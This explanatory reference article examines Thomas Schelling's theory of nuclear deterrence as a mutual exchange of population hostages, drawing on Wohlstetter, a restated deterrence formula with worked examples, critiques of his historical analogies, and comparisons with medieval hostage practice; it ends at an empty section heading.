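# Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence as reciprocal hostage-holding

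## Schelling and the nuclear standoff he was explaining

Thomas Schelling argued that a stable standoff between two nuclear powers works like the old exchange of hostages between rulers who did not trust each other. Each power can destroy the other's population even after being attacked, so each has a reason not to attack. The hostages are whole nations, and they remain in their own countries. Schelling set out the idea in a handful of texts between 1959 and 1966, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

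### An economist of bargaining

Schelling was born in California in 1921 and trained as an economist, but he spent much of his early career in government. He recounts in his *Autobiography* (2006) that he left Harvard in 1948 to work on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. He spent two and a half years in Copenhagen and Paris, then joined the White House staff that came to manage foreign aid. He moved to Yale in 1953.

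Much of this work was negotiation, and it kept confirming an idea Schelling had held since graduate school. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his short memoir from 1993, calls the idea commitment and explains that a bargainer can gain by limiting his own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Now he won't pay more, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

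The house comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the book that made his name. It treats strikes, price wars, blackmail, unruly children and nuclear threats as versions of one problem, in which two parties want different things but both badly want to avoid certain outcomes. Schelling suggested calling the subject "the theory of precarious partnership". He assumed that both parties calculate their advantage coolly because, he said, this makes theory easier to build. He left for later judgment whether the result resembles real behaviour or caricatures it.

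His articles on bargaining attracted the attention of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. According to the historian Benjamin Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), RAND invited Schelling for the summer of 1957, and he returned for a full year in 1958. By July 1961, Wilson writes, he was working on a classified paper on nuclear strategy for the Berlin crisis, which went into President Kennedy's weekend reading. The Harvard Gazette's obituary, *Thomas Schelling, game theory pioneer, 95* (2016), credits him with the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also quotes Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, on how thoroughly Schelling's view had spread among the civilian leadership. Obituaries from a person's own university tend to be generous, but this one also reports that critics saw his influence in the bombing of Vietnam. Schelling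 published his second major book on strategy, *Arms and Influence*, in 1966. He lost much of his standing in Washington after he opposed the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and he shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2005.

### The fear of surprise attack

By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and bombers to carry them, and intercontinental missiles were on the way. Neither country could protect its cities. Schelling found it discouraging to think of an air defence with only a 50 percent chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb, and he doubted that the United States could do even that well. In October 1958, *Strategic Surrender* in Air & Space Forces Magazine discussed an attack that might kill anywhere from 15 to 90 million Americans, a range that suggests how little anyone knew.

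Officials worried most about a surprise attack. President Eisenhower told reporters in early 1954 to "multiply the effect of Pearl Harbor". American bombers were the obvious target because a sudden attack could catch them on the ground, so the remedy was to get them into the air faster. In 1957 a government panel, the Gaither Committee, recommended that bombers be ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base. By that October, according to Wilson, the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, was already putting up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert.

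This created a new danger, because crews that had to take off within fifteen minutes had to act on thin evidence. The Air Force responded with a procedure called "fail-safe," in which bombers would fly to a set point and continue to their targets only if they received a further order. When the head of Strategic Air Command briefed the National Security Council on it in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw at once that the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made the same point publicly that month. He had read a press report that bombers had already taken off because meteorites and birds had appeared on American radar screens.

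Schelling was in London that spring, on leave from Yale, writing *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The paper starts with a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects the same of him, so a small temptation to shoot first might grow as each man's fear increases the other's, until somebody fires.

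Schelling first tried to capture this in a simple game with two players and two moves, attack or wait. The game failed because, depending on the starting numbers, either both players attacked or neither did, and the fear never built up by degrees. So he replaced the decision to attack with a warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, such as seagulls taken for bombers, and each false alarm may set off a war. Each side adjusts its system to the danger it sees in the other. A side that makes its system more sensitive usually becomes more dangerous, and the other side adjusts in turn.

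Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side answers a one-point rise in the other's chance of attacking by mistake with a half-point rise in its own, the successive rises shrink toward zero. If each answers with a two-point rise, they keep growing. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two rates of response is less than one.

Wilson argues that Schelling took this test from the models of national income he had built as a young economist, and that it owed little to game theory, for which the Nobel committee honoured him. The evidence is good, since the mathematics matches and so does some of the vocabulary, including the word "multiplier", although Schelling never acknowledged the connection. Either way, the paper shows that he thought the main danger was the two governments stumbling into a nuclear war because each feared the other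 would strike first. He didn't expect either to choose one.

### The basic vocabulary

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by threatening a response that the other side would rather avoid. A driver who keeps going at a junction deters cross traffic because the other drivers don't want their cars damaged, even though a crash would hurt him too. In 1960, the United States threatened to destroy Soviet society with nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked.

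A *first strike* is an attack that begins a nuclear war, usually aimed at the other side's nuclear weapons. An example would have been a Soviet missile attack that hit American bomber bases before the crews could take off. A *retaliatory force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to hit back. The number of weapons a country has in peacetime is therefore a poor measure of its ability to retaliate. In Schelling's example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

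*Counterforce* means aiming at the enemy's weapons and military forces rather than its cities. A country can do this in a first strike, for example by attacking missile sites, or after the other side has started the war. In June 1962 McNamara proposed that, if war came, the United States should attack Soviet forces and give Moscow a strong incentive to spare American cities. In a passage of *Arms and Influence*, reprinted by the blog Isegoria in *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling notes that people nicknamed this the "counterforce strategy".

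*Mutual assured destruction* is the condition in which each side could destroy the other's society even after being attacked first. Two countries that keep all their bombers on open runways are not in that condition. Either could destroy the other, but whichever attacks first may escape retaliation by destroying the other's bombers on the ground. If they put their weapons on submarines that nobody can find, attacking first no longer helps, because the other side can still retaliate.

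### Why owning the bomb is not enough

Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence "is not automatic." In the late 1950s many people saw no important difference between the runway case and the submarine case, because they assumed that neither superpower would dare use the bomb when both had it. Wohlstetter, who led a group at RAND that had spent years studying how easily an attacker could destroy American bomber bases, thought this view badly wrong. His paper reached a wide public when *Foreign Affairs* printed it in January 1959.

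Wohlstetter's best example rebuts a remark by the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had said that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be folly, since ten hydrogen bombs are terrible enough. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one of them surviving an attack on that scale would be about one in a million. Any already in the air would have to get past alerted air defences. Deterrence depended on how many bombs the Soviet Union expected to land on it, and in this case it could expect almost none.

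Surviving is also only one of the things a retaliatory force has to do. Wohlstetter counted six hurdles:

1. The force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Someone must make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. They must penetrate the air defences.
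6. They must destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these hurdles deters nobody, and measures that help at one often hurt at another. Submarines, for instance, are hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Buying more of everything didn't solve the problem either. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing about 16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

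Wohlstetter also argued that a leader decides whether to attack by comparing the risks of attacking with the risks of waiting. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Wohlstetter could imagine Soviet leaders who expected to lose far fewer than that in a well-planned first strike, and who feared something worse if they waited, such as a revolt spreading from the satellite states or an American attack. For them, striking first would be the smaller risk. Holding a population hostage therefore deters its leader only if retaliation looks worse to him than whatever else he fears.

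Wohlstetter's forecasts of Soviet strength were guesses about weapons that mostly didn't exist yet, and he said that such matters were "wildly uncertain". He also had a stake in the conclusion, since he had pressed the Air Force for years to protect its bombers. But the argument about the ten bombers depends very little on his forecasts, because it applies to any force that sits in known places within reach of an enemy with enough accurate missiles.

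Wilson found from Wohlstetter's papers that Wohlstetter and Schelling had influenced each other. In a draft from September 1958, a few months after Schelling's London paper had circulated at RAND, Wohlstetter pencilled in that the balance was "unstable", struck the word out, and wrote instead that it took great ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". Schelling's paper had shown little awareness of the difference between striking first and striking second, which he learned from Wohlstetter during his year at RAND. By December 1958 Schelling was writing that the balance is stable when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

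The hostage account depends on the borrowed idea that each side can retaliate after a first strike. If a first strike can disarm the victim, the victim can no longer threaten the attacker's population, so the two sides have not exchanged hostages.

### Where the hostage idea appears

- **1959:** *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, Schelling's chapter in *NATO and American Security*, a collection that Klaus Knorr edited. It is the longer original of a chapter in his first book on strategy.
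- **1960:** *The Strategy of Conflict*, which makes the comparison briefly in chapter 1 and more fully in chapter 10, the shortened version of the 1959 piece.
- **Fall 1960:** *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an article on arms control in the journal *Daedalus*, which reprinted it in 2005.
- **1966:** *Arms and Influence*. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, connects hostages with the power to hurt, and a later chapter treats cities as hostages while a war is going on.

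## Hurting as a means of bargaining

A country with a strong enough army can seize a province without persuading its owner to give it up. It can also hurt people until someone decides to hand the province over, which is the subject of the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Schelling believed that Western strategists had neglected this use of force and that nuclear weapons had made it central to relations between the great powers.

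### Brute force and coercion

*Brute force* means taking or holding something by strength, whatever the other side wants. *Coercion* means changing the other side's choice by threatening a loss. It includes deterrence and *compellence*, the use of a threat to make someone act or stop acting. Coercion relies on the *power to hurt*, the ability to inflict losses that bring no direct gain but can influence someone who wants to avoid them. An army can use brute force on weeds or a flood, but it can't coerce them, because they have nothing to lose and no decision to make.

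Schelling illustrates the difference with two strategies that the historian Lynn Montross attributed to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Khan used brute force, killing the people he defeated on the Mongol principle that they could never become friends of the victors. Later he drove captives ahead of his army, including women, children and old men, so that anyone who resisted would hit them first. Schelling writes that hostages "represent the power to hurt in its purest form." The strategy worked only if the defenders cared about the captives.

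The same violence can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them were using brute force, while soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave were using coercion, though the victims might have noticed no difference. The classification can also depend on whose decision is being considered. Gunfire that makes soldiers run away coerces them, but it is brute force against their general, who is in no danger himself and only loses some of his strength.

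Opposing strengths can cancel out, since two evenly matched armies may be unable to take anything from each other. The power to hurt doesn't cancel in the same way. Two countries that can burn each other's cities may each be less willing to start, but both can still do it, and both can suffer terribly.

Retaliation is also no defence. Schelling points out that killing a hundred million people in the Soviet Union would not stop a Soviet attack, especially as the United States was threatening to do it after the attack had happened. The threat could only help beforehand, by influencing the people who would decide whether to attack.

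Coercion can obtain things that strength alone can't, because it makes use of the victim's own efforts. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman twists his arm and eases the pressure as long as the man keeps walking. Schelling finds the same principle in the American capture of Mexico City in 1847. The army took the city by force, but the United States wanted the Mexican government to concede Texas, New Mexico and California. With its capital held hostage, the government gave way, and the Americans used little brutality.

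The Americans didn't have to say what they could do to the city. Earlier in the war, General Scott had shelled the port of Vera Cruz for two days, and the foreign consuls had asked him for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused because he was counting on their distress to help bring about a surrender.

### Why the threat works best unused

Burning Mexico City would have gained the United States nothing and destroyed what it was offering to give back. The power to hurt is therefore most useful when held in reserve. Only harm still to come can influence the victim, since he can do nothing about harm he has already suffered.

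In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the book, Schelling takes an example from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to find out where the money is. The prisoner keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat can't tell anybody anything, and the prisoner knows it. The captain puts the knife away.

A successful threat can therefore look like peace. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling still says German violence made the Danes submit. Similarly, he argues that a prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by locking up many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds if it holds very few. But a prison may also be empty because nobody wanted to commit a crime.

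People who rely on threats often use some violence to show that they mean it. Schelling quotes Xenophon's account of a Persian leader who burned down several villages and then sent prisoners into the hills to warn the other inhabitants that their villages would be next. Schelling reads the atomic bombs of 1945 the same way. The bomb on Hiroshima destroyed some factories, but he thinks its political target was "the survivors in Tokyo", who could still surrender.

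### What a threat needs in order to work

Threats often fail. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count, and that stronger states in general have got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time. These figures come mostly from attempts at compellence, which is harder than deterrence, but they show that the ability to hurt someone is not enough to make a threat succeed.

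Schelling didn't think it was enough either. In about a page he gives five conditions:

1. **The threatener knows what the adversary treasures.** When Athenian exiles and Spartans besieged the tyrant Hippias on the Acropolis, he had plenty of food and could probably have outlasted them. Then they caught the defenders' children on their way out of the country, and Hippias agreed to leave Attica within five days.
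2. **The adversary knows what the threatener demands.** He may also need to know what the threatener is *not* demanding.
3. **The harm depends on what the adversary does.** A man who faces certain death may be terrified, but he has no reason to cooperate.
4. **Compliance brings safety.** This is *assurance*: the promise, stated or implied, that the threatened harm will not come if the other side complies.
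5. **The two sides' interests are not wholly opposed.** The threatener must care more about what the adversary does than about making him suffer, and complying must cost the adversary less than the threatened pain. Otherwise they have nothing to bargain over.

Assurance is easy to overlook because people rarely say it aloud. "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't." Schelling had learned this from his own children. His vague threats to get angry sometimes impressed one child until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," which meant that obeying could no longer prevent his anger.

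Assurance is usually easier to give when deterring than when compelling. Schelling recalled in 2008 that he coined the word "compellence" because English had no good term for a threat meant to bring about an action. A driver who parks across a road can wait forever, and the other driver has to decide whether to crash. But a driver who wants to clear the road must get up speed, set a deadline and convince the man in the way that moving will be enough. The assurance behind a deterrent threat also becomes a little more credible each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots. A retreating army has no such record to go on, and may wonder whether giving up one mile will just lead to a demand for another.

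### The deterrence condition

Schelling gives his conditions in words. The formula here, the *deterrence condition*, is this reference's own restatement of them.

Suppose a leader is considering an attack. Let G be his gain from attacking and L the loss he would suffer if the threatened harm came. Let p be the probability of that loss if he attacks, and q the probability of the same loss if he holds back. Attacking is then worth G − pL to him on average, and holding back is worth −qL. Holding back is better when −qL is greater than G − pL, which rearranges to:

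**(p − q) × L > G**

In words, the threat deters an attack when the extra expected loss that the attack brings exceeds the gain.

Suppose G = 20, L = 100 and p = 0.9. If q is 0.1, attacking adds 0.8 × 100 = 80 to the leader's expected loss, four times his gain, so he holds back. If q is 0.75, attacking adds only 15, which is less than his gain, so he does better to attack. Retaliation is as likely and as harmful as before, but he now expects to lose almost as much if he does not attack. With these numbers, the threat stops deterring him once q reaches 0.7.

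| Situation | L | p | q | Extra expected loss | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, good assurance | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | 20 | Deters |
| Strong threat, poor assurance | 100 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 15 | 20 | Fails |
| Weak threat, good assurance | 100 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 15 | 20 | Fails |
| Strong threat, poor assurance, double the harm | 200 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 30 | 20 | Deters |

Each of Schelling's conditions bears on L, G, p or q. The threatener finds a large L by knowing what the adversary treasures. Clear demands and harm that depends on conduct keep p and q apart, and assurance keeps q low. A threatener who enjoys the adversary's pain will hurt him whether or not he obeys, so q rises toward p. If obeying is worse for the adversary than the threatened pain, then G is greater than L and no threat can work, because p − q is never more than 1.

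Poor assurance weakens deterrence as much as a weak threat does. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.75 has the same effect as cutting p from 0.9 to 0.25. Economists who study crime also subtract q from p, with p as the chance of punishing a guilty person and q as the chance of punishing an innocent one. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that, in the standard theory, convicting the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. They argue that convicting the innocent has the larger effect if people dislike risk or feel losses more keenly than gains.

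Lando (2006) objects in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that thieves also risk being convicted through mistaken identity, since they can still go to prison for somebody else's theft. Stealing doesn't remove this risk, so the risk gives them little reason to steal. This is a good point about thieves, but it applies much less to nuclear war. A thief can go to prison twice, but a country that has lost its cities to retaliation can't lose them again in a war that starts by accident. So if retaliation is nearly certain, almost any risk the country faces while holding back weakens deterrence.

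The formula simplifies by assuming that the leader weighs gains and losses on one scale and goes by averages. It also assumes that he would lose the same amount whether he struck first or was attacked, although a successful first strike might weaken the retaliation. Suppose he would lose 60 to retaliation if he attacked first, but 100 if he waited and the enemy attacked. If he puts the chance of retaliation at 0.9 and the chance of an enemy attack at 0.4, attacking raises his expected loss from 40 to 54. The difference of 14 is less than his gain of 20, so he attacks. If he would lose 100 in both cases, the difference would be 50 and he would hold back.

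Schelling had described this fear of surprise attack in 1958. In the formula, a large part of each superpower's q was the chance that the other would attack first. Bombers on fifteen-minute alert were supposed to raise the Soviet Union's p by making retaliation more certain. They could also raise its q, because they looked like bombers about to attack.

### When threats and assurances pull apart

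Pauly calls this problem the "assurance dilemma". What a state does to make its threat believable often makes its promise of restraint less believable. Iraq is his clearest example. In the 1990s the United States wanted Saddam Hussein to give up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and sanctions were the punishment. Iraq destroyed the programmes and let inspectors in, but it never fully disclosed what it had done. Its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever they did. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In this account, q had risen almost to p, and he saw little point in complying.

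Pauly worked from recordings and documents that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, so the evidence for what Saddam thought is unusually direct. It is less clear that better assurances would have changed his behaviour, since he had other reasons to keep his secrets. Pauly also finds that assurances don't have to be perfect, because when the punishment for defiance is more severe, targets will accept a bigger risk of being harmed even if they comply. The formula gives the same result, since q has to stay below 0.7 when L is 100 but can go up to 0.8 when L is 200.

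Power can also make a promise of restraint harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, reports a survey experiment from March 2018 in which 1,028 Americans imagined that China was demanding recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had gone on to press for more. Participants found the threat more believable and the promise of restraint less believable when China was stronger. They found the promise more believable when China had kept to the Vietnamese deal, and they were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

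The respondents were ordinary citizens answering questions about an imaginary dispute in which China was trying to compel the United States rather than deter it. Cebul and colleagues think assurance was much less of a problem between the Cold War superpowers, because it seemed believable that each would leave the other alone if the other held back. That is probably right for most of the period, since a government that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to attack an enemy that is holding back. It was less obviously true in a crisis, when either side might think the other was about to strike first.

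Pauly argues in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that compellence can undermine deterrence, and that getting North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons is a compellent goal. He wants military signals on the peninsula to support deterrence, because a government that expects pressure whether or not it attacks has less to gain by holding back.

### What nuclear weapons changed

Schelling did not think that the number of people nuclear weapons could kill was what made them new. "Against defenseless people," he wrote, they could do little "that cannot be done with an ice pick." Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without them, through bombing, blockade, invasion and disease. This would have been slow and gruesome, but the country had the resources to do it.

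In earlier wars, civilians usually became defenseless only after the army protecting them was defeated. In the First World War, the Germans left most French civilians unharmed because they couldn't reach them without breaking through the Allied lines, not because they hoped the Allies would spare German civilians. By the time one side had the power to hurt on a large scale, the other had been defeated and could do nothing comparable in return.

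Nuclear weapons reversed this sequence. A country can now hurt the enemy's population without winning first, because missiles can reach cities while the defending army is still intact. Winning also no longer protects a country's own population, because the losing side can fire missiles too. Two rivals can therefore hold each other's people hostage at the same time. Schelling added that in an all-out war, a country might have to destroy the enemy nation in order to destroy its forces, and would then have no enemy population left to spare.

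Aircraft had already made it partly possible to hurt an enemy without first defeating its army. Germany's V-2 rockets flew over the Allied armies and hit London, but they carried ordinary explosives and didn't do enough damage to force a decision. Schelling thought blockade and strategic bombing in Europe also did too little, since the Allies still had to defeat the German army. His history therefore includes many failed attempts at coercion.

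Nuclear weapons also made the harm fast. To kill 80 million Japanese by older methods, Americans would have had to keep killing long after they had won and their anger had cooled, and Schelling didn't believe they would have. He could imagine them killing 200 million Russians, because it might be over before anyone had time to reconsider. This is a guess about psychology, and some of his own evidence counts against it, since the governments that fought the First World War had years to reconsider and kept fighting. Still, a war that lasts a few hours leaves little time for talks or second thoughts, so any restraint has to begin during the war rather than after it.

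Owning the bomb does not automatically produce any of this, as Wohlstetter had warned. Schelling compares countries with vulnerable weapons to two gunfighters in a Western, who can each kill the other, although often only the slower one dies. He also imagines weapons that easily survive attack but can be dropped only one a day. A war fought with them would look more like a long terror campaign, with time to negotiate between explosions.

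Schelling fits these changes into three stages in the way war has involved ordinary people in western Europe since the seventeenth century:

- **From about 1648 to Napoleon**, monarchs fought over territory, mostly with hired troops. Soldiers often trampled crops and robbed villagers, but hurting them served little purpose. It damaged the prize, and the villagers had no say in the war. Many cared little which king they ended up with.
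- **From Napoleon to the Second World War**, whole nations fought. People cared who won, worked in the war economy and could influence whether the fighting went on, so hurting them might now achieve something. But an army generally had to win before it could hurt them decisively, and the threat of further violence did most of its work in surrender talks and occupation.
- **In the nuclear age**, governments can threaten the enemy's population during the war itself, whether they are winning or losing. They may also hold back for the same reason. In Korea both sides fought ferociously, but without nuclear weapons and without attacks on Chinese territory. In 1962 McNamara extended the idea of restraint to nuclear war.

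The stages are more useful for showing when civilians become worth threatening than as a history of war. Schelling says the order describes only western Europe over three hundred years. Ancient armies often killed or enslaved the whole population of a defeated city, so war didn't become steadily harsher toward civilians.

### The charge of arguing by analogy

Delmar, who reviewed the book in New Left Review, distrusted this use of history. He wrote that Schelling claimed to use his examples as illustrations but really used them as "a series of analogies". In Delmar's reading, Schelling treated the Soviet intervention in Budapest in 1956 as a repeat of Xenophon's Persian campaign and compared small countries to puppies that needed house-training. Delmar also mocked Schelling's suggestion that the Crusaders at Jerusalem in 1099 might, with more time, have married the women they raped.

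Schelling (1966) had already partly conceded the point in the preface to *Arms and Influence*, saying that he used historical examples "usually as illustration, not evidence", and that Caesar and Thucydides would be worth reading for ideas even if they were fiction. This is a fair defence of the main argument. Even if Genghis Khan never marched captives in front of his army, the story still illustrates the difference between killing people and using them as hostages. The deterrence condition does not depend on events in Mexico either. Its conclusion follows from the assumptions about gain, loss and probability, so a critic has to show that one of them is wrong.

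Not all of Schelling's examples support his theory. In her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, Anne-Marie Slaughter notes that he gathers cases of deliberate cruelty from ancient Greece to Algeria, but then says that hurting civilians usually didn't decide the great wars of the previous century. Sherman's march through Georgia, for example, didn't become the model for later American strategy.

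But Delmar's complaint is serious where Schelling makes claims about what happened. Schelling says that the Soviet Union crushed Budapest and thereby cowed Poland. Perhaps it did, but Xenophon is not evidence of what Soviet leaders intended or why the Poles stayed quiet. The argument about speed has the same weakness. A massacre in 1099 can suggest that hot-blooded people do things they would later avoid, but it is poor evidence of how a nuclear-armed government would behave. Vivid examples also can't show how often threats work, so Pauly's low success rates are a useful corrective.

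Delmar's other charge was that Schelling was inconsistent, since he treated the principles of international relations as timeless while claiming that nuclear weapons had revolutionised them. This is less convincing. Schelling thought the power to hurt was ancient and that what had changed was when it became available, and to whom. He quotes Churchill telling the House of Commons in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, that two powers able to inflict equally hideous injuries on each other would probably both hold back. Churchill admitted that he couldn't prove this in theory, and the war that began five years later showed that bombers with ordinary explosives weren't enough to make it true.

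## Populations as exchanged hostages

A *hostage* is a person or thing that someone keeps unharmed on condition that another party, who values it, behaves in a certain way. Schelling applied the idea to nuclear strategy to make an ugly conclusion seem less strange. He argued that if deterrence rests on punishment, each side should want the enemy to dread even the few bombs it would have left after being attacked, and he quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie on the possible need for "super-dirty" bombs. He wrote that this stops seeming novel once one sees the balance of terror as a massive modern version of the exchange of hostages. The passage is only one paragraph long, but an earlier chapter on threats and promises introduces the ideas behind it.

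### Five premises and an unsigned bargain

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. No court or other authority will enforce a promise between the two enemies.
2. Neither trusts the other to keep a promise voluntarily.
3. Each can destroy the other's population even if the other attacks first.
4. Each government values its own population more than anything it could gain by attacking.
5. Each knows all this, and knows that the other knows it.

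So each side has a reason not to attack as long as the other holds back, and the two in effect have an unsigned bargain. Schelling calls it "a tacit understanding backed by a total exchange of all conceivable hostages." He assumes, without saying so in that paragraph, that governments value their people.

Enemies want hostages because they have neither courts nor trust to secure their promises. Britain and France can each destroy the other's cities with submarine-launched missiles, but nobody describes them as exchanging hostages, because neither wants security against the other. Schelling says that enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish and some way of telling when punishment is due. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but only the victim could punish it.

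People who deal with each other regularly can often manage without courts, because anyone who cheats loses future business. A government planning to destroy its enemy in one blow has no such business to lose. Schelling notes that a large transaction can sometimes be split into small steps, so that each side can test the other before going further. Two countries can disarm this way, but they cannot split a promise never to launch a surprise attack into small steps that test whether the other side will keep it.

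Schelling wanted the United States to be able to retaliate, and also to assure the Soviet Union "that we know that he knows it." Suppose American forces could survive an attack and Soviet leaders knew this, but Washington wasn't sure they knew. Washington might then expect an attack and strike first to forestall it. Soviet leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first themselves, even though they had never doubted that the United States could retaliate.

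In his 1960 article on arms control, Schelling pointed to a bargain that already existed between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had gone for some time without testing nuclear weapons, although they had no written agreement, no detailed terms and no right to inspect each other. Each was giving up improvements to its weapons, and each probably expected the other to resume testing if it did. The bargain ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A government that broke the moratorium lost only the other side's restraint about testing, whereas one that launched a nuclear attack stood to lose its cities.

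Schelling limits the argument in a footnote. He says he is discussing "only the problem of major surprise attack" and that the implications for a policy such as civil defence also depend on other dangers, including limited war, mischief by a third party and less than massive retaliation. The bargain therefore secures only a promise not to start a war by trying to destroy the other country. It doesn't stop the two from fighting over Korea or putting pressure on Berlin. Holding Soviet cities hostage also gives no protection against a third country that doesn't care what happens to them.

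Some 180 million Americans and more than 200 million Soviet citizens were held as security for this one promise, and Schelling also conceded that the United States might not want to exchange "quite that many hostages" with this particular enemy.

### Hostages given and hostages taken

*Hostages in the Middle Ages*, by the historian Adam Kosto, describes hostages as people whom one party gave to another to guarantee anything from a treaty to a financial transaction. The old institution usually worked this way, though the word "hostage" now suggests a kidnapping. In *The State of Play*, Bennett and Weikert write that fostered sons and betrothed daughters could serve much the same purpose as hostages, and they call such an arrangement "a promise of peace held in the body of a person."

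Savaric de Mauléon, for example, was a nobleman from Poitou who became King John's prisoner in 1202 and later his liegeman. In 1205 he gave the king hostages for his loyalty, including his nephew Hugh. According to the Magna Carta Project, Hugh passed from the custody of the king's chamberlain to that of the earl of Derby, who received him in May 1206 with instructions for guarding him.

Savaric handed Hugh over, with or without Hugh's consent, but neither superpower handed anyone over. Each put the other's people at risk by building bombers and missiles, so it is more natural to say that each took hostages. Schelling's answer was that a country that agrees to leave its people undefended has made hostages of them "without bothering to put them physically into the other's possession." But in 1960 there was no such agreement, and neither country could have protected its cities anyway. Each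 had taken hostages at about the same time, and "exchange" describes that only loosely.

A lord who sends his nephew to the king as a hostage gives some evidence that he means to keep his word, since he would lose the boy by breaking it. The Soviet Union revealed nothing about its intentions merely by having cities within range of American bombers. The threat to those cities might restrain it, but couldn't help Washington judge beforehand whether the Soviet government could be restrained.

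Nuclear weapons also changed how hostages are held. Medieval hostages needed keepers, who sometimes put them in chains. That may be why the Magna Carta Project has noticed only one who escaped from confinement, a Welshman named Owen, in 1172. Caesar, as governor of Gaul, preferred to keep several hundred hostages from the tribes he thought unreliable, and Schelling explains that this let him threaten them without sending an expedition each time. With nuclear weapons, the hostages can stay at home thousands of miles away, and missiles replace the keepers. A side that lost its missiles to a first strike would therefore lose its hostages.

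Traditional hostages were few and individually chosen. A nephew or favourite son was useful because the ruler who gave him up would miss him. Nuclear weapons threaten everyone, so the side holding them doesn't have to guess whom the other side's leaders love. The threat covers the leaders' families as well as people the leaders may care nothing about.

Hostages who secured a debt could expect to go home when somebody paid it. Under nuclear deterrence, populations remain hostages indefinitely because they secure a continuing promise not to attack, and every child born in Chicago or Leningrad becomes a hostage at birth.

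The historical record offers less support for deterrence by hostages than Schelling's use of it suggests. A medieval hostage's life was in principle forfeit if his side broke the agreement, but *Hostages in the Middle Ages* finds that violations were common and executions rare. So hostages can't have stayed alive mainly because their side kept its promises. Often the holder must have had the right to kill a hostage and chosen not to, since killing him wouldn't undo the breach and would end whatever use the holder could still make of him. Hostage-taking could be useful without reliably deterring violations, but a nuclear power that relies on hostages needs its enemy to believe it would kill them.

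### Hippias and the children

Hippias surrendered Athens to recover the defenders' children, a clear case of hostages being taken rather than exchanged. The children fit the definition of hostages because the besiegers kept them unharmed on condition that he leave, but he held none of the besiegers' children in return. The besiegers were also using the children to compel him to leave, whereas nuclear hostages are supposed to deter a government from starting a war.

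The hostage-takers' hold on Hippias ended as soon as he complied, and twenty years later he returned with the Persian army that landed at Marathon. A nuclear power doesn't release its hostages when a crisis ends, so the other side still has a reason to behave.

Schelling himself connects the story to modern weapons, writing that if a weapon can kill children at long distance, "they do not need to be caught first." He is right about the power to hurt, which explains why he tells the story in his chapter on coercion. But the story is a poor model of a hostage exchange, because only one side had anything to lose.

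### The kindergarten exchange

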